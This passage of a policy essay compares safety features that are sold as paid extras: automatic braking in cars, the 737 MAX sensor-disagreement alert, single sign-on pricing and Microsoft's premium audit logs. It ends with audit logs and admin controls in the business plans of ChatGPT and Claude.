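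Few pickup buyers moved up to a version with the warning. In the 2022 model year, 22.6% of Chevrolet Silverados and 28.8% of Ram 1500s had it, according to Repairer Driven News' *Consumer Reports finds it costs thousands more to a add ‘critical’ vehicle* (2023). At about that time, General Motors, which makes the Silverado, was fitting AEB to 73% of its lighter vehicles, and Stellantis, which makes the Ram, to 96%. The gap is wide, though the comparison is imperfect because the warning figures each cover a single model and the AEB figures cover a company's whole range of lighter vehicles. In January 2026 Consumer Reports' *Automakers* (2026) was still collecting signatures against carmakers that charge hundreds or thousands of dollars more for proven safety features.

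The pledge required only a fairly basic system. It had to cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that hit the obstacle at 15 mph instead of 25 would pass. The pledge didn't require pedestrian detection, yet by 2020 thirteen of the fifteen best-selling models had it as standard. Safety ratings probably contributed, because both IIHS and Consumer Reports rewarded carmakers for including it.

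The 2025 target also had a loophole for heavy vehicles. It applied to a maker's whole output, so a company could leave AEB off most of its big pickups and still reach 95%. In 2023 General Motors had met the overall threshold with AEB on just 6% of its vehicles between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds, although these do the most damage to whatever they hit. Stellantis was the last company to meet the final goal, in the production year that ended in August 2026, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

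NHTSA's 2024 rule requires much more. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark, and most makers must comply by September 2029. The agency expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued to overturn it. The press release announcing the lawsuit, *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), calls AEB a "game-changing safety technology". The group's members were willing to fit the brakes but objected to the required performance and the cost.

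The court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the government reviewed the rule. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes carmakers as in limbo. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031, because 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light in its preliminary tests. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that the technology has progressed less than expected. According to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and pointed out that the Transportation Department is also speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA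 makes the change final.

The pledge quickly made a modest version of the feature universal, but people are still arguing about a good version ten years later. An AI provider's plan table that lists "audit logs" for every customer could hide the same difference between a modest version and a good one.

### The 737 MAX: an alert that came with something else

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too steep, the wings stop producing enough lift. Boeing sold airlines an optional cockpit indicator that displayed it. A separate "AOA disagree" alert was supposed to warn pilots when the plane's angle-of-attack sensors gave conflicting readings.

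Airlines weren't meant to pay extra for the alert. Boeing had fitted it to every new plane of the previous 737 generation since 2006, according to a passage from the Lion Air accident report reproduced in a mailing-list post, *US House Transportation Committee Preliminary Report into Boeing 737 MAX*. Business Jet Traveler reports that regulators certified it as a standard feature on the MAX too. But the alert depended on the optional indicator and did not work on about 80% of the fleet, which implies that only about a fifth of the planes had the option.

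Boeing knew about the fault by 2017. It planned a software fix for 2020 and did not acknowledge the problem until after the first crash, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*. Boeing maintained that the alert was not a safety feature and that pilots did not need it to fly safely. Even if that was right, airlines did not know that their planes differed from the certified design.

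Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing a total of 346 people. In both cases, bad sensor data set off MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. On the Lion Air flight, it activated more than twenty times while the pilots tried to counter it. One of the options sold to airlines controlled a warning, but passengers could not have known that or which options their airline had bought.

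*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee, rejects any single cause for the crashes that killed 346 people. It attributes them to faulty design, wrong assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, Boeing's secrecy and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The deaths therefore cannot be explained simply by an airline saving money on an indicator. The report's chapter on the alert describes at least three missed opportunities to catch a faulty sensor, and it seems right to treat the lack of a working alert as a missed opportunity rather than the cause. A working alert would have told the crew that the sensors disagreed, but it would not have stopped MCAS, which Boeing had kept out of the pilots' manual. It might have been more useful on the ground, by giving mechanics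 a reason to check the sensor before the next flight.

Airlines could not buy the protection that mattered most, because MCAS relied on one sensor even in planes with every option. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing never passed that finding to the FAA, since no rule required it to. In 2015, Boeing employees asked about the reliance on one sensor. Boeing redesigned MCAS to use two sensors only after the crashes, when the MAX was grounded worldwide.

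### Why AI oversight is harder to judge

Outsiders could settle the argument about ESC without the carmakers' help because they knew which models had it, how many were on the road and how many had crashed. IIHS can also buy a car and drive it at a dummy to test it. Outsiders can likewise check whether an AI service records a given event, or try to trick a model into answering a dangerous question. But nobody has a comparable count of the harm, because there is no national register of AI agents' mistakes, such as emailing the wrong client, and no figure for how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

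ESC also works even if the driver doesn't know it is there, whereas an audit log prevents nothing unless somebody reads it. Two customers with the same log may get very different protection, so an average effect like the 33% fall in fatal crashes would be hard to estimate and might be of little use to a particular customer.

The evidence for electronic stability control (ESC) took about a decade to collect, from crashes of cars whose equipment stayed the same after they left the factory. AI providers change their models every few months, so the system an oversight feature was monitoring would be replaced long before anyone had ten years of data on the feature.

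The most troublesome difference between cars and AI agents is that police can count crashes involving cars without ESC, but a company without logs may never find out that its agent leaked a file, so the leak goes uncounted. Customers on the cheapest plans could therefore look safer than they are, which weakens the evidence that might persuade a provider or a regulator to give them logs.

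## Single sign-on as a paid feature, 2018 to 2026

Single sign-on (SSO) is a closer parallel to AI audit logs than any car part. It is software, so a seller can turn it on for every customer at once, and nobody counts the break-ins it would have prevented. Software companies have long reserved it for their "enterprise" plans, often at such a high price that critics call the extra charge the "SSO tax".

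### How SSO came to mark the enterprise plan

With single sign-on (SSO), each worker uses one account, run by an identity provider such as Okta, Microsoft or Google. *Barriers to Single Sign-On (SSO) Adoption for Small and Medium-Sized Businesses* (2024), by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes the steps. When a worker opens a design tool, for example, the tool sends her to the identity provider to log in, so the tool never handles her password. The provider gives her a digital ticket, and the tool checks it with the provider before letting her in.

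Single sign-on is most useful when an employee leaves. A company may use dozens of services, and it can stop a former employee from logging in to any of the connected ones by disabling one account. The company can also require everyone to use a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key, and see in one place who logged in to what.

An intruder who breaks into a company's single sign-on (SSO) provider may get into everything that relies on it. After attackers got into Okta's support system in 2023, some specialists advised companies to keep their security tools off SSO. CISA reports that analysts still thought the benefits outweighed the risk.

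SSO was an enterprise feature partly because it was fiddly to set up. Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds them up, created its Enterprise plan for large customers that wanted invoices, custom contracts and dedicated support. Knecht writes in *Every Cloudflare feature, available to everyone* that features launched on that plan didn't have to be simple, because Cloudflare's staff could help customers set them up. Cloudflare added SSO to the plan in 2018, and its staff manually helped thousands of customers with it over the next seven years.

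Other companies charged extra for SSO to increase revenue. Ben Orenstein, who co-founded the remote pair-programming company Tuple, explains in *SSO should be table stakes* (Orenstein, 2022) that large customers' security departments often insist on SSO, while small customers don't care about it. He advises founders who want to maximise revenue to put SSO in an enterprise plan at two to five times the normal price. Tuple had charged about double and "made a bunch of money".

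### The list of vendors that charge

In October 2018, Rob Chahin, a developer who had built single sign-on (SSO) himself, started a public list of companies that charge heavily for it, according to his repository, *sso-wall-of-shame* (2018). The list, published at sso.tax, compares the price of a basic business plan with the price of the cheapest plan that includes SSO. Chahin ignores free and single-person plans and assumes a small team with no volume discount. He accepts that SSO costs something to maintain, and leaves out companies that add only about 10% for it.

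By mid-2026 the list had about 150 companies. Of these, 104 had a percentage increase in the main table, with a median of about 156%, so a typical listed company charged roughly two and a half times its basic price for a plan with SSO. These are some of the better-known names, with monthly prices per user:

| Service | Without SSO | With SSO | Increase | Entry updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | $15.99 | $19.99 | 25% | October 2023 |
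| Slack | $7.25 | $12.50 | 72% | June 2023 |
| Docker | $9 | $24 | 167% | October 2023 |
| GitHub | $4 | $21 | 425% | April 2020 |
| Airtable | $10 | $60 | 500% | October 2019 |

Another forty or so companies give no price for SSO and ask customers to call.

The list is good evidence that the practice exists, but poor evidence of how common it is or how much SSO itself costs. Contributors add only companies that charge extra for SSO, so the median leaves out those that don't. The price gap also covers everything else in the more expensive plan. Kinkaid (2024), in *Upselling Cybersecurity*, points out that a large company may need that plan anyway, for example to connect the service to Salesforce, and would never have considered the cheaper one. Kinkaid, a security consultant, otherwise agrees with Chahin.

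The largest increase on the list probably comes from comparing different units. Appsmith, which sells a tool for building business software, is listed at $15 per user without SSO and $2,500 with it, an increase of 16,567%. If the $2,500 is a flat monthly fee, a customer with a hundred users would pay only 67% more. Coursera's SSO price is exactly 25 times its base price, which probably reflects a minimum number of seats.

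Many entries are also old. About a quarter of those in the main table date from 2020 or earlier, and Chahin's repository had 208 open issues in February 2025. Volunteers had started a fork of *sso-wall-of-shame* because they thought the original had gone dormant, although it has had new entries since. The entry for Bitrise, which sells tools for building mobile apps, shows SSO tripling the price in 2019. Langhammer's *How small companies get taxed out of security* reports that by October 2023, Bitrise included standard SSO on its cheaper plans and reserved only custom set-ups for the expensive ones.

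The Slack entry has a different problem, which is that Slack's cheapest paid plan includes SSO through Google, as Gaynor notes in *The SSO Tax is Smart Business, and Bad Security*. The higher price is for SAML, an older standard that many large companies use to connect their own login systems. A ten-person firm that already uses Google for email may pay nothing extra for SSO.

### What small firms told CISA

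CISA published its study in May 2024. It spoke to companies that sell SSO, contractors that run computer systems for other firms, network auditors, non-profits, and small and medium-sized firms that had adopted SSO or were considering it. It found many participants through existing contacts and asked them to suggest others. It doesn't report how many people took part, and it warns against generalising from them to all small firms.

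Firms complained that the plan with SSO cost more per user, often required a minimum number of users, and made them pay for extras they didn't want. The minimum can matter more than the price per user. Suppose a six-person firm pays $10 per user each month, and the plan with SSO costs $25 per user with a minimum of 25 users. The price per user is two and a half times as high, but the firm's monthly bill rises from $60 to $625.

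But price was only one obstacle. Many firms had nobody with the time or skill to set up SSO, and some had old software that couldn't support it. Sellers thought their instructions were good enough, while customers called them incomplete, vague and often wrong. Even experienced users had to contact support repeatedly. Some firms saw SSO as an unnecessary expense, or took an interest only after an incident.

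CISA doesn't estimate how many more firms would use SSO if it were free. Its sample probably understates indifference to SSO, since it left out firms that had never thought about it. The sellers CISA describes recruiting provide the login service itself, as Okta does. CISA doesn't list the software companies that charge customers to connect to that service as a separate group of participants, although they had the most to explain.

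The study mainly recommended that sellers stop bundling SSO with premium features. It also called for better instructions and more flexible seat minimums, including a way for small firms to pool licences through a shared contractor. CISA and the National Security Agency had already gone further in 2023, in guidance quoted in the study, saying that every plan aimed at businesses should include SSO, but neither the guidance nor the study's recommendations were binding.

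### Does SSO cost much to supply?

Sellers often defend the higher price by citing support costs, which are real. Klaas Pieter Annema, who briefly managed the team that maintained SSO at the design company Sketch, said that supporting Google and Microsoft logins was easy but that login systems large companies had built themselves took up a huge amount of time. Langhammer quotes him saying that Sketch created a rotating support job largely for these customers. Gaynor adds that customers who set up SSO wrongly can lock themselves out entirely.

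Orenstein, on the other hand, says that after a little automation SSO cost Tuple close to nothing. He was explaining why he had given up the money, so he had little reason to understate the cost. But Tuple's customers may have had simpler systems than Sketch's.

WorkOS charges $125 a month, or $1,500 a year, to connect one customer, which gives a rough estimate of what SSO costs a vendor to provide. GitHub's two plans in the table differ by $17 per user per month, so a customer with 500 users would pay $102,000 a year more for the plan with SSO, before any discount. A five-person customer would pay only $1,020 more, which is less than the connection costs. This comparison leaves out GitHub's support staff, and the more expensive plan includes much more than SSO.

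The cost of providing SSO therefore best justifies charging extra for tiny customers and companies with unusual login systems. It could justify a set-up fee or a charge for custom connections like Bitrise's. It can't justify a large per-user charge, which brings in the most money from big customers even though much of the cost is fixed. Chahin made a similar point in a post quoted in *Explaining the backlash to the SSO tax* (Moore, 2024), asking whether keeping SSO running really accounts for two thirds of a product's cost if SSO triples the price.

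Offering SSO is also getting cheaper for software makers. In February 2026 Auth0, which sells them login components, added self-service SSO and SCIM to its free plan (Davies 2026, *Auth0 B2B Plans Upgraded*).

### Do large customers pay for small ones?

A better defence is that charging for SSO lets sellers keep their basic plans cheap. In *An unpopular perspective on the SSO tax*, O'Leary imagines a seller with half its customers willing to pay anything below $10 and the other half anything below $40. With one price, the seller does best at about $39, serving only the richer half. With two prices, it could charge $5 and $36 and earn $41 from each pair of customers instead of $39. The poorer customers would get the product, and the richer ones would pay less. O'Leary runs a company that helps software makers offer SSO, and he admits that the example is contrived.

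The example is more contrived than O'Leary suggests. A seller that could freely set both prices would charge about $9 and $39, earning $48 from each pair, and the richer customers would save nothing. Sellers have to leave large customers some savings when those customers could switch to the cheap plan, as in the earlier example of sixty small firms and forty large ones. Even then, small firms benefit only if the seller would otherwise have priced them out. If O'Leary's richer customers would pay only up to $15, a seller limited to one price would earn more by charging everyone $9 than by selling only to the richer customers.

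Cloudflare offers SSO on its free plan, and Tuple added it to every plan without a surcharge. These examples are evidence against the claim that cheap plans would disappear if sellers gave everyone SSO. But both companies had other things to sell to large customers, and a company whose enterprise plan offered little besides SSO might have to raise its basic price.

The argument also requires SSO to be a good sign of who can pay. Patrick McKenzie, a software entrepreneur whom Moore quotes, calls SSO a particularly powerful way to separate customers because wealthy, sophisticated companies increasingly have to buy it. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell is more cautious. In *Site of Shame* (2020), he says that no single feature separates customers perfectly, which is why sellers bundle several.

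Zeltser argues in *Withholding Single Sign-On from SaaS Customers is Bad for Business and Security* that needing SSO is no longer a sign of a large budget, because even small organisations need it. Tuple's revenue suggests that the sign was reliable enough in the past, but it must become less reliable as small firms adopt SSO.

Sellers could instead charge by company size. O'Leary dislikes the idea, comparing it to Britain's inspectors looking for unlicensed televisions, but notes that Docker charges customers above a certain number of employees. Docker is also on Chahin's list of sellers that charge extra for SSO, so it evidently didn't give SSO to everyone else even though it could charge large companies directly.

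### Breaches and who bears them

Critics say that small firms need protection too, and that their breaches harm others. Small firms are less able to make up for missing SSO, because many have no security staff to check by hand that every former employee's accounts are closed.

Langhammer, whose company sells identity software, cites the 2013 attack on the American retailer Target, in which the intruders got in through a contractor. The attack shows how a breach can spread from one company to another, but not that SSO would have stopped it. Neither CISA's study nor Chahin's list estimates how many breaches SSO would prevent at small firms. Some small firms can get much of the benefit from other measures, such as a password manager and a second proof of identity at each login.

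I think the critics are right about the direction of the effect, but nobody has shown its size.

The case for including basic SSO is fairly strong even without an estimate of how many breaches it prevents, because a simple Google or Microsoft connection costs so little that it wouldn't have to prevent many to be worthwhile.

Withholding SSO can also hurt the seller. Zeltser points out that without it the seller must rely on its own login code and protect its customers' login details. In the earlier example, the seller gave everyone logs once each customer without them cost it more than $6 a month. Sellers that still withhold SSO presumably think the revenue from charging for it outweighs their own risk.

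Even careful customers can't turn on a security feature that their plan doesn't include. Mitchell is right, though, that security isn't the seller's duty alone, since no seller can protect a reckless customer.

Gaynor makes the best objection to a legal ban, though he agrees that charging for SSO makes small firms less secure. He argues that if the law required sellers to include every security feature in their cheapest plans, they might stop developing the optional ones. This objection is stronger against a general rule than against including SSO, because most of these companies have already built SSO. He suggests giving everyone basic SSO and charging for SAML, SCIM and central control of groups and roles.

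### Who dropped the charge

Mitchell predicted that shaming sellers would fail and that only competition would change their prices. The companies that moved SSO to cheaper plans give a mixture of reasons:

- Tuple added SSO to every plan in June 2022. Orenstein says that charging for it had always felt "kind of gross", and that the company was now profitable enough to stop. He expected to lose money in the short term.
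- Tailscale, which sells private networking software, had always included some SSO but restricted paid identity providers to certain plans in 2023. It dropped the restriction a year later. According to Tailscale's *SSO tax, cut* (2024), a customer's choice of identity provider turned out to say little about which other features it needed, apart from automatic management of users and groups.
- Exoscale, a European cloud company, opened SSO to all organisations in September 2025, having previously required certain support plans, as Exoscale's *SSO* (2025) records.
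- Cloudflare made SSO free for everyone the same month, according to Cloudflare's *SSO for all* (2025). Knecht says that almost every team wanted it, and that making features available without a salesperson would force Cloudflare to make them easier to use.

These are companies' own accounts, written partly as advertising, so the moral reasons they give deserve some scepticism. The commercial reasons are more convincing. Tailscale found that its dividing line didn't separate customers usefully, and removing it affected few users. Cloudflare wanted customers to set up features themselves, which also reduces the support cost that had helped to justify the charge. CISA's study can't have prompted Tuple or Tailscale, because both made their changes before it came out.

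Other companies still charge for single sign-on but no longer require customers to buy an enterprise plan to get it. Vercel, which hosts websites, used to restrict SAML single sign-on to Enterprise customers and now sells it as an add-on to its Pro plan, according to Vercel's *SAML SSO is now available to Pro teams*.

The older practice of charging extra for SSO continues. In January 2026 Stainless, which makes tools for software developers, launched custom SSO for Enterprise customers only (Belo, 2026, *Enterprise single sign-on*). A February 2026 entry on sso.tax lists the hosting company Railway's price as $20 without SSO and $2,000 with it. Security audits give sellers little reason to change. Kinkaid explains that most audits examine how a company controls its own staff's access, not whether it offers SSO to customers.

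When a company stops charging for SSO, it may start using another security feature to sell its expensive plan. Tuple's new enterprise benefits included "better auditing and control" as well as service guarantees and custom terms. Tailscale kept SCIM as a premium feature in 2024, arguing that it was more a convenience than a basic protection, but has since included it in its Standard plan. A small customer may therefore get SSO but still have to pay for an enterprise plan to get audit logs, as Claude's Team customers do.

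## Microsoft's paid security logs and their release, 2021 to 2025

Until 2023, Microsoft's standard audit log for business email did not record when somebody opened a message. Customers had to buy a premium version to get that record. In June 2023 the US State Department used the record to detect spies in its mailboxes, while other victims could not see what the spies had read. Within five weeks Microsoft promised to include the record in the standard version. Outsiders know more about this pricing decision than about most because Congress had already questioned the company about its logs and a government board later investigated the intrusion.

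### Two versions of the same log

In 2021 Microsoft called the two versions Basic Audit and Advanced Audit, and it later renamed them Purview Audit (Standard) and Purview Audit (Premium). Government customers got the basic version with a G3 licence and the advanced one with the more expensive G5. The equivalent business licences were E3 and E5.

In written answers to a House committee, Microsoft (2021) said that Basic Audit recorded more than 400 kinds of event and kept the records for 90 days. Advanced Audit kept records of email, shared documents and logins for a year, or for ten years with a further add-on. It recorded few extra kinds of event: two for government customers, covering reading and sending email, and another two for everyone else, covering searches. But only Advanced Audit recorded which messages an intruder had read, which is mostly what the victim of an email break-in wants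 to know.

The committee also asked how much more the better licence cost. Microsoft replied that pricing depended on many factors and gave no figure. ProPublica later put the retail price of G5 at nearly 60% above that of G3. The difference paid for a suite of security products, so the price of the log is hard to isolate, as was the price of single sign-on. Microsoft also sold a smaller add-on to G3, which included other features too.

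Microsoft defended the 90-day limit in *Addressing Audit Log Storage for U.S. Federal Government Customers* as a way of giving customers a choice. They could download the records and store them, hand them to a security company, or pay Microsoft to keep them for longer. A customer with enough staff could get around the limit this way, but could not download the missing email record because the software never created it.

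### An order to keep logs

The complaints began with the SolarWinds attack, discovered in late 2020, in which Russian hackers got into nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies. CISA warned that records of the hackers' activity from more than 90 days earlier were probably gone. At a hearing in February 2021, Representative Jim Langevin asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whether logging was a "profit center". Smith replied that everything the company did, apart from its philanthropy, was "designed to generate a return". Two months later, Microsoft offered federal customers Advanced Audit free for a year, but fewer accepted than the company had hoped.

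In August 2021 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-21-31, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), which ordered agencies to keep better logs. It gave them a year to collect the most important records and two years to collect all the records it listed. Agencies had to keep Microsoft's audit logs in active storage for twelve months and in cold storage for another eighteen, according to CISA's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023).

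The order applied to agencies but not to the companies that sold to them. An agency with a G3 licence now needed thirty months of records, but the service kept them for only three months, so the agency had to export them or pay more. A rule like this makes the premium version more valuable to buyers but gives the seller no reason to cut its price.

Nextgov's *Security Specialists* (2022) reported that Microsoft began marketing a discounted logging package in February 2022 as a way to comply. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, called this a step in the right direction but said that such tools shouldn't come at a price. AJ Grotto, a security researcher at Stanford, was more worried about what would happen when free trials ran out. He said no agency would then choose to reduce its security by cancelling.

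The order didn't work well. By the final deadline in August 2023, 20 of the 23 agencies that government auditors examined had not reached the top logging level, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). The agencies blamed a lack of staff, which cheaper logs would not have solved, as well as technical problems and poor sharing of threat information.

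### How the State Department caught the intruders

Microsoft calls the group behind the 2023 intrusion Storm-0558, and several investigators link it to the Chinese government. The group had somehow obtained a signing key, the secret code Microsoft's login system uses to stamp the digital tickets that let people into their accounts. Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and should have retired it by 2021. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the group use it to open the mailboxes of companies and governments too.

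From at least mid-May 2023, the hacking group Storm-0558 read email at 22 organisations and in 503 personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that studied major incidents for the US government. Better passwords would not have prevented the break-in, because the intruders were forging Microsoft's own sign-in tokens, and Microsoft had not noticed them.

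The State Department had bought G5 licences, so it had a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records each time a person or program opens an item in a mailbox and identifies the program. The department's security staff had worked out which programs normally read its email and written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for anything unusual. On 16 June the alert went off several times. The activity could have been innocent, and the alert had been wrong before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. CISA and the FBI knew of no other log that would have revealed the intrusion.

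Microsoft told the Commerce Department a week later that it was a victim too. Commerce didn't have G5 licences. Microsoft switched on the premium log for it, but the log recorded only activity from then on. Microsoft had never collected the earlier records for customers who weren't paying for them, so Commerce couldn't buy them afterwards. It had to rely on partial data from Microsoft. Microsoft first dated the theft to 21 June, then supplied logs showing that the intruders had got in by 6 June. The British victims had no premium logs either, so British investigators couldn't check what Microsoft told them about earlier activity.

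Having the log would not have guaranteed that a customer caught the spies. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed this very large log in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. The State Department's alert drew on three years of experience with odd behaviour in its mailboxes.

But the department's discovery also led Microsoft to the 21 other organisations, which had paid nothing towards it. One watchful customer with good logs may therefore be enough to detect a flaw in a shared service. Each victim still needs records of its own mailboxes to work out what the intruders took. That need is a better argument than detection for giving the log to customers who may not look at it until something goes wrong.

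### The promise and the slow release

On 12 July 2023, CISA and the FBI urged organisations to turn on Microsoft's premium logging, which required a G5 or E5 licence. The recommendation was awkward for CISA because its adviser Bob Lord had complained the year before about companies that charged more for logs. He said security features were "customer rights" and "not luxury goods", according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Concurs with CISA, Expands Audit Capabilities in Purview Product*.

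A week later, Microsoft announced that standard customers would get the email record and more than 30 other types of log data previously limited to premium customers. It would also keep their records for 180 days instead of 90. The changes were to begin in September. In 2021 Microsoft had told Congress of only two to four extra kinds of event, so either the premium version had grown since then or Microsoft was counting differently. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Bows to Pressure to Free Up Cloud Security Logs* reported that CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said the agency had been working with Microsoft for more than a year.

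The release took much longer than the promise suggested. Microsoft spent six months testing the new logs with a few federal agencies and opened them to all civilian agencies in February 2024. A Microsoft specialist wrote in a post that SC Media quoted that providing them to customers worldwide would "take time", and that the company would release them in phases to watch the load on its systems. By 2025, CISA was publishing a guide to the logs for public and private organisations on the standard version.

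In its Secure by Design guidance, CISA says software makers should build in protection instead of leaving it to customers, and should provide "high-quality audit logs to customers at no extra charge or additional configuration." Microsoft's release nearly met this standard. It turned most of the new logs on automatically, but customers had to enable two that recorded searches, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins broadening free cloud logging capabilities*. In May 2024 CISA also invited software makers to sign a voluntary pledge, with no penalty for falling short, whose goals included giving customers better evidence of intrusions.

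In March 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board objected that some cloud companies sold detailed logging as part of a paid package, as Microsoft had until recently, and wrote that this "course of business should stop." It recommended that cloud companies record all access to customers' business data, including access by their own staff, and give customers the records for at least six months without extra charge. It also wanted the government to make free logs a condition of approving cloud services for federal use. But it accepted that many customers would still need to buy tools to analyse the records.

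These recommendations were not binding. The Board was also not entirely independent of the earlier campaign, because its members included senior officials from CISA and the White House budget office, both of which had worked with Microsoft on the release.

The Board found a more serious gap in Microsoft's own records, which lacked the logs needed to establish how or when Storm-0558 had stolen the key. As with the 737 MAX's reliance on a single sensor, customers could not have bought the missing protection on any plan.

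### Free upgrades that agencies later paid for

Microsoft had meanwhile been giving federal agencies security features that went well beyond logs, but only temporarily. Before a White House meeting on cybersecurity in August 2021, the administration told the company that the government's existing licences should include its advanced security tools. An executive told ProPublica that giving them away permanently was a "nonstarter". Microsoft instead offered agencies the G5 security features free for up to a year and pledged $150 million in technical services.

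Consultants installed the software at the agencies and trained staff. Former salespeople said this was partly to avoid a repeat of the weak response to the free audit trial and partly to make the upgrades hard to remove. They said every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer was paying for G5 after its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 or 2023. Many civilian agencies upgraded too. Sales staff also advised agencies to save money by dropping rival security products, which the bundle had made redundant.

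Microsoft replied that its "sole goal" was to meet an urgent government request while foreign hackers were attacking agencies. It pointed out that nobody had to buy the licences at the end, and said customers kept them because they worked well. Several lawyers thought the deals might have broken rules on gifts to agencies or on fair competition, which Microsoft denied.

The investigation relies on eight former Microsoft employees, most of them anonymous, and the main one quoted by name now works for a competitor. Their account is still believable because it matches what Grotto predicted before most of the renewals. The Defense Department's former technology chief didn't really dispute it. He said Microsoft was surely trying to win more business, like any company, and that the department chose the product because "we knew it worked". The agencies may well have been safer during the free year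 and less able to leave Microsoft afterwards.

ProPublica has since compared the offer to AI deals the US government announced in 2025 that let agencies get ChatGPT for $1 and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. This is a fair warning about renewal prices, though a chatbot may be easier to replace than a set of security tools that runs across a whole department.

### Why Microsoft changed its mind

The intrusion clearly determined the timing. Members of Congress had criticised the charge since early 2021 and CISA had been negotiating for more than a year, but Microsoft had offered only trials and discounts. It made the permanent change eight days after disclosing the break-in. The break-in was also unusually embarrassing because customers had needed a premium licence to see the results of Microsoft's own mistakes. In the invented price list for logs, the seller gave them to everyone once customers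 without logs cost it more than it gained by withholding them, and a scandal can raise that cost quickly.

Pressure from a powerful customer also mattered. The federal government, one of Microsoft's largest customers, got the new logs first. A small company with the same complaint would surely have had to wait for someone else to make it. But the government was just as large a customer in 2021, when it got only a free year, so its buying power was not enough by itself.

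Low cost is the weakest of the three explanations. Microsoft has published no figure for the cost of the extra logs, and its caution about capacity suggests that supplying them to everybody was not trivial. Low cost presumably helps to explain why Microsoft extended the change to all its customers and not only the government. But it doesn't explain why Microsoft acted when it did, since there's no sign that the cost fell sharply in the summer of 2023.

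Microsoft also stood to lose less revenue by making the logs free in 2023 than in 2021. The Defense Department had moved to G5 for a range of security tools and was unlikely to return to G3 just because one log had become free. Microsoft could still charge for many other features, which now include software for governing AI agents. A company whose expensive plan offered little besides logs would probably have resisted longer.

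### The free minimum and the paid layer

The release moved the line between the two versions without removing it:

| | Standard in 2021 | Standard after the release | Premium after the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of access to email | No | Yes | Yes |
| Default storage | 90 days | 180 days | One year for the main services |
| Customer can set a longer period | No | No | Yes |
| Export to the customer's own systems | Yes | Yes | Yes, at higher speed |
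| Microsoft's "intelligent insights" | No | No | Yes |

Customers used to pay extra to have Microsoft record an important event at all. Now they pay mainly for longer storage, faster access and help with analysis. The new pricing is easier to defend because longer storage costs more to provide, and customers who don't want to pay Microsoft for it can keep their own copies. Viewing and exporting the logs requires no additional licence, according to Tenable's *CISA SCuBA M365 Defender v1.5.0*, which reproduces CISA's recommended settings. But someone has to export the records before they expire, which is easier for a bank than for a five-person firm.

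Six months of records would have covered the month or so that Storm-0558 spent in the mailboxes before the State Department noticed, but would not be enough for a slower investigation. In September 2023 Microsoft suggested that the group might have got its key from a system crash in April 2021, so a worried customer would want to check more than two years of logs. A later update to *Microsoft to broaden access to cloud security logs following China e-mail hack* (Foley, 2023) quotes the analyst Wes Miller, who said that E3 customers could look back only to June 2023. Even E5 customers could look back only to September 2022, unless they had made other arrangements.

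Storing everything for that long may not be worthwhile, however. In May 2026 the White House budget office withdrew M-21-31. Vought (2026) wrote in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* that keeping vast quantities of data without a clear use had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. An analyst interviewed by CyberScoop questioned withdrawing M-21-31 before its replacement was fully in place.

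The replacement requires agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Microsoft's free 180-day retention roughly covers the first requirement, but an agency on the standard version still has to export its records or pay for premium storage to meet the second.

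## AI subscriptions and their controls, 2023 to 2026

Microsoft now gives its standard business customers a basic log of their email at no extra charge. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't done the same for their smaller business customers. The cheaper business plans for ChatGPT and Claude include single sign-on, which used to distinguish the enterprise plans, but not audit logs, a compliance API or SCIM.

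### How the plans took shape

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise in 2023 without SCIM or a compliance API. It added both in July 2024, according to its *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024). Until then, large customers had no advantage over small ones in these two features. OpenAI aimed the compliance API at finance, healthcare, law and government, where rules often require organisations to keep records. In December 2025 it added separate logs of administrators' actions, sign-ins and the use of Codex, its coding agent.

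Claude Enterprise followed in September 2024, and Anthropic dates most of the events in its audit log to that month. Anthropic's *Claude Code and new admin controls for business plans* (2025) introduced a compliance API almost a year later. At first companies had to buy the Enterprise plan through a salesperson, but in February 2026 Anthropic began selling it online as well (*Claude Enterprise, now available self-serve*, 2026). This weakens one possible reason for leaving logs and SCIM out of the Team plan, which is that customers need help setting them up. Cloudflare had kept SSO for large customers while its staff had to help them set it up, but Anthropic now expects some Enterprise customers to manage on their own.

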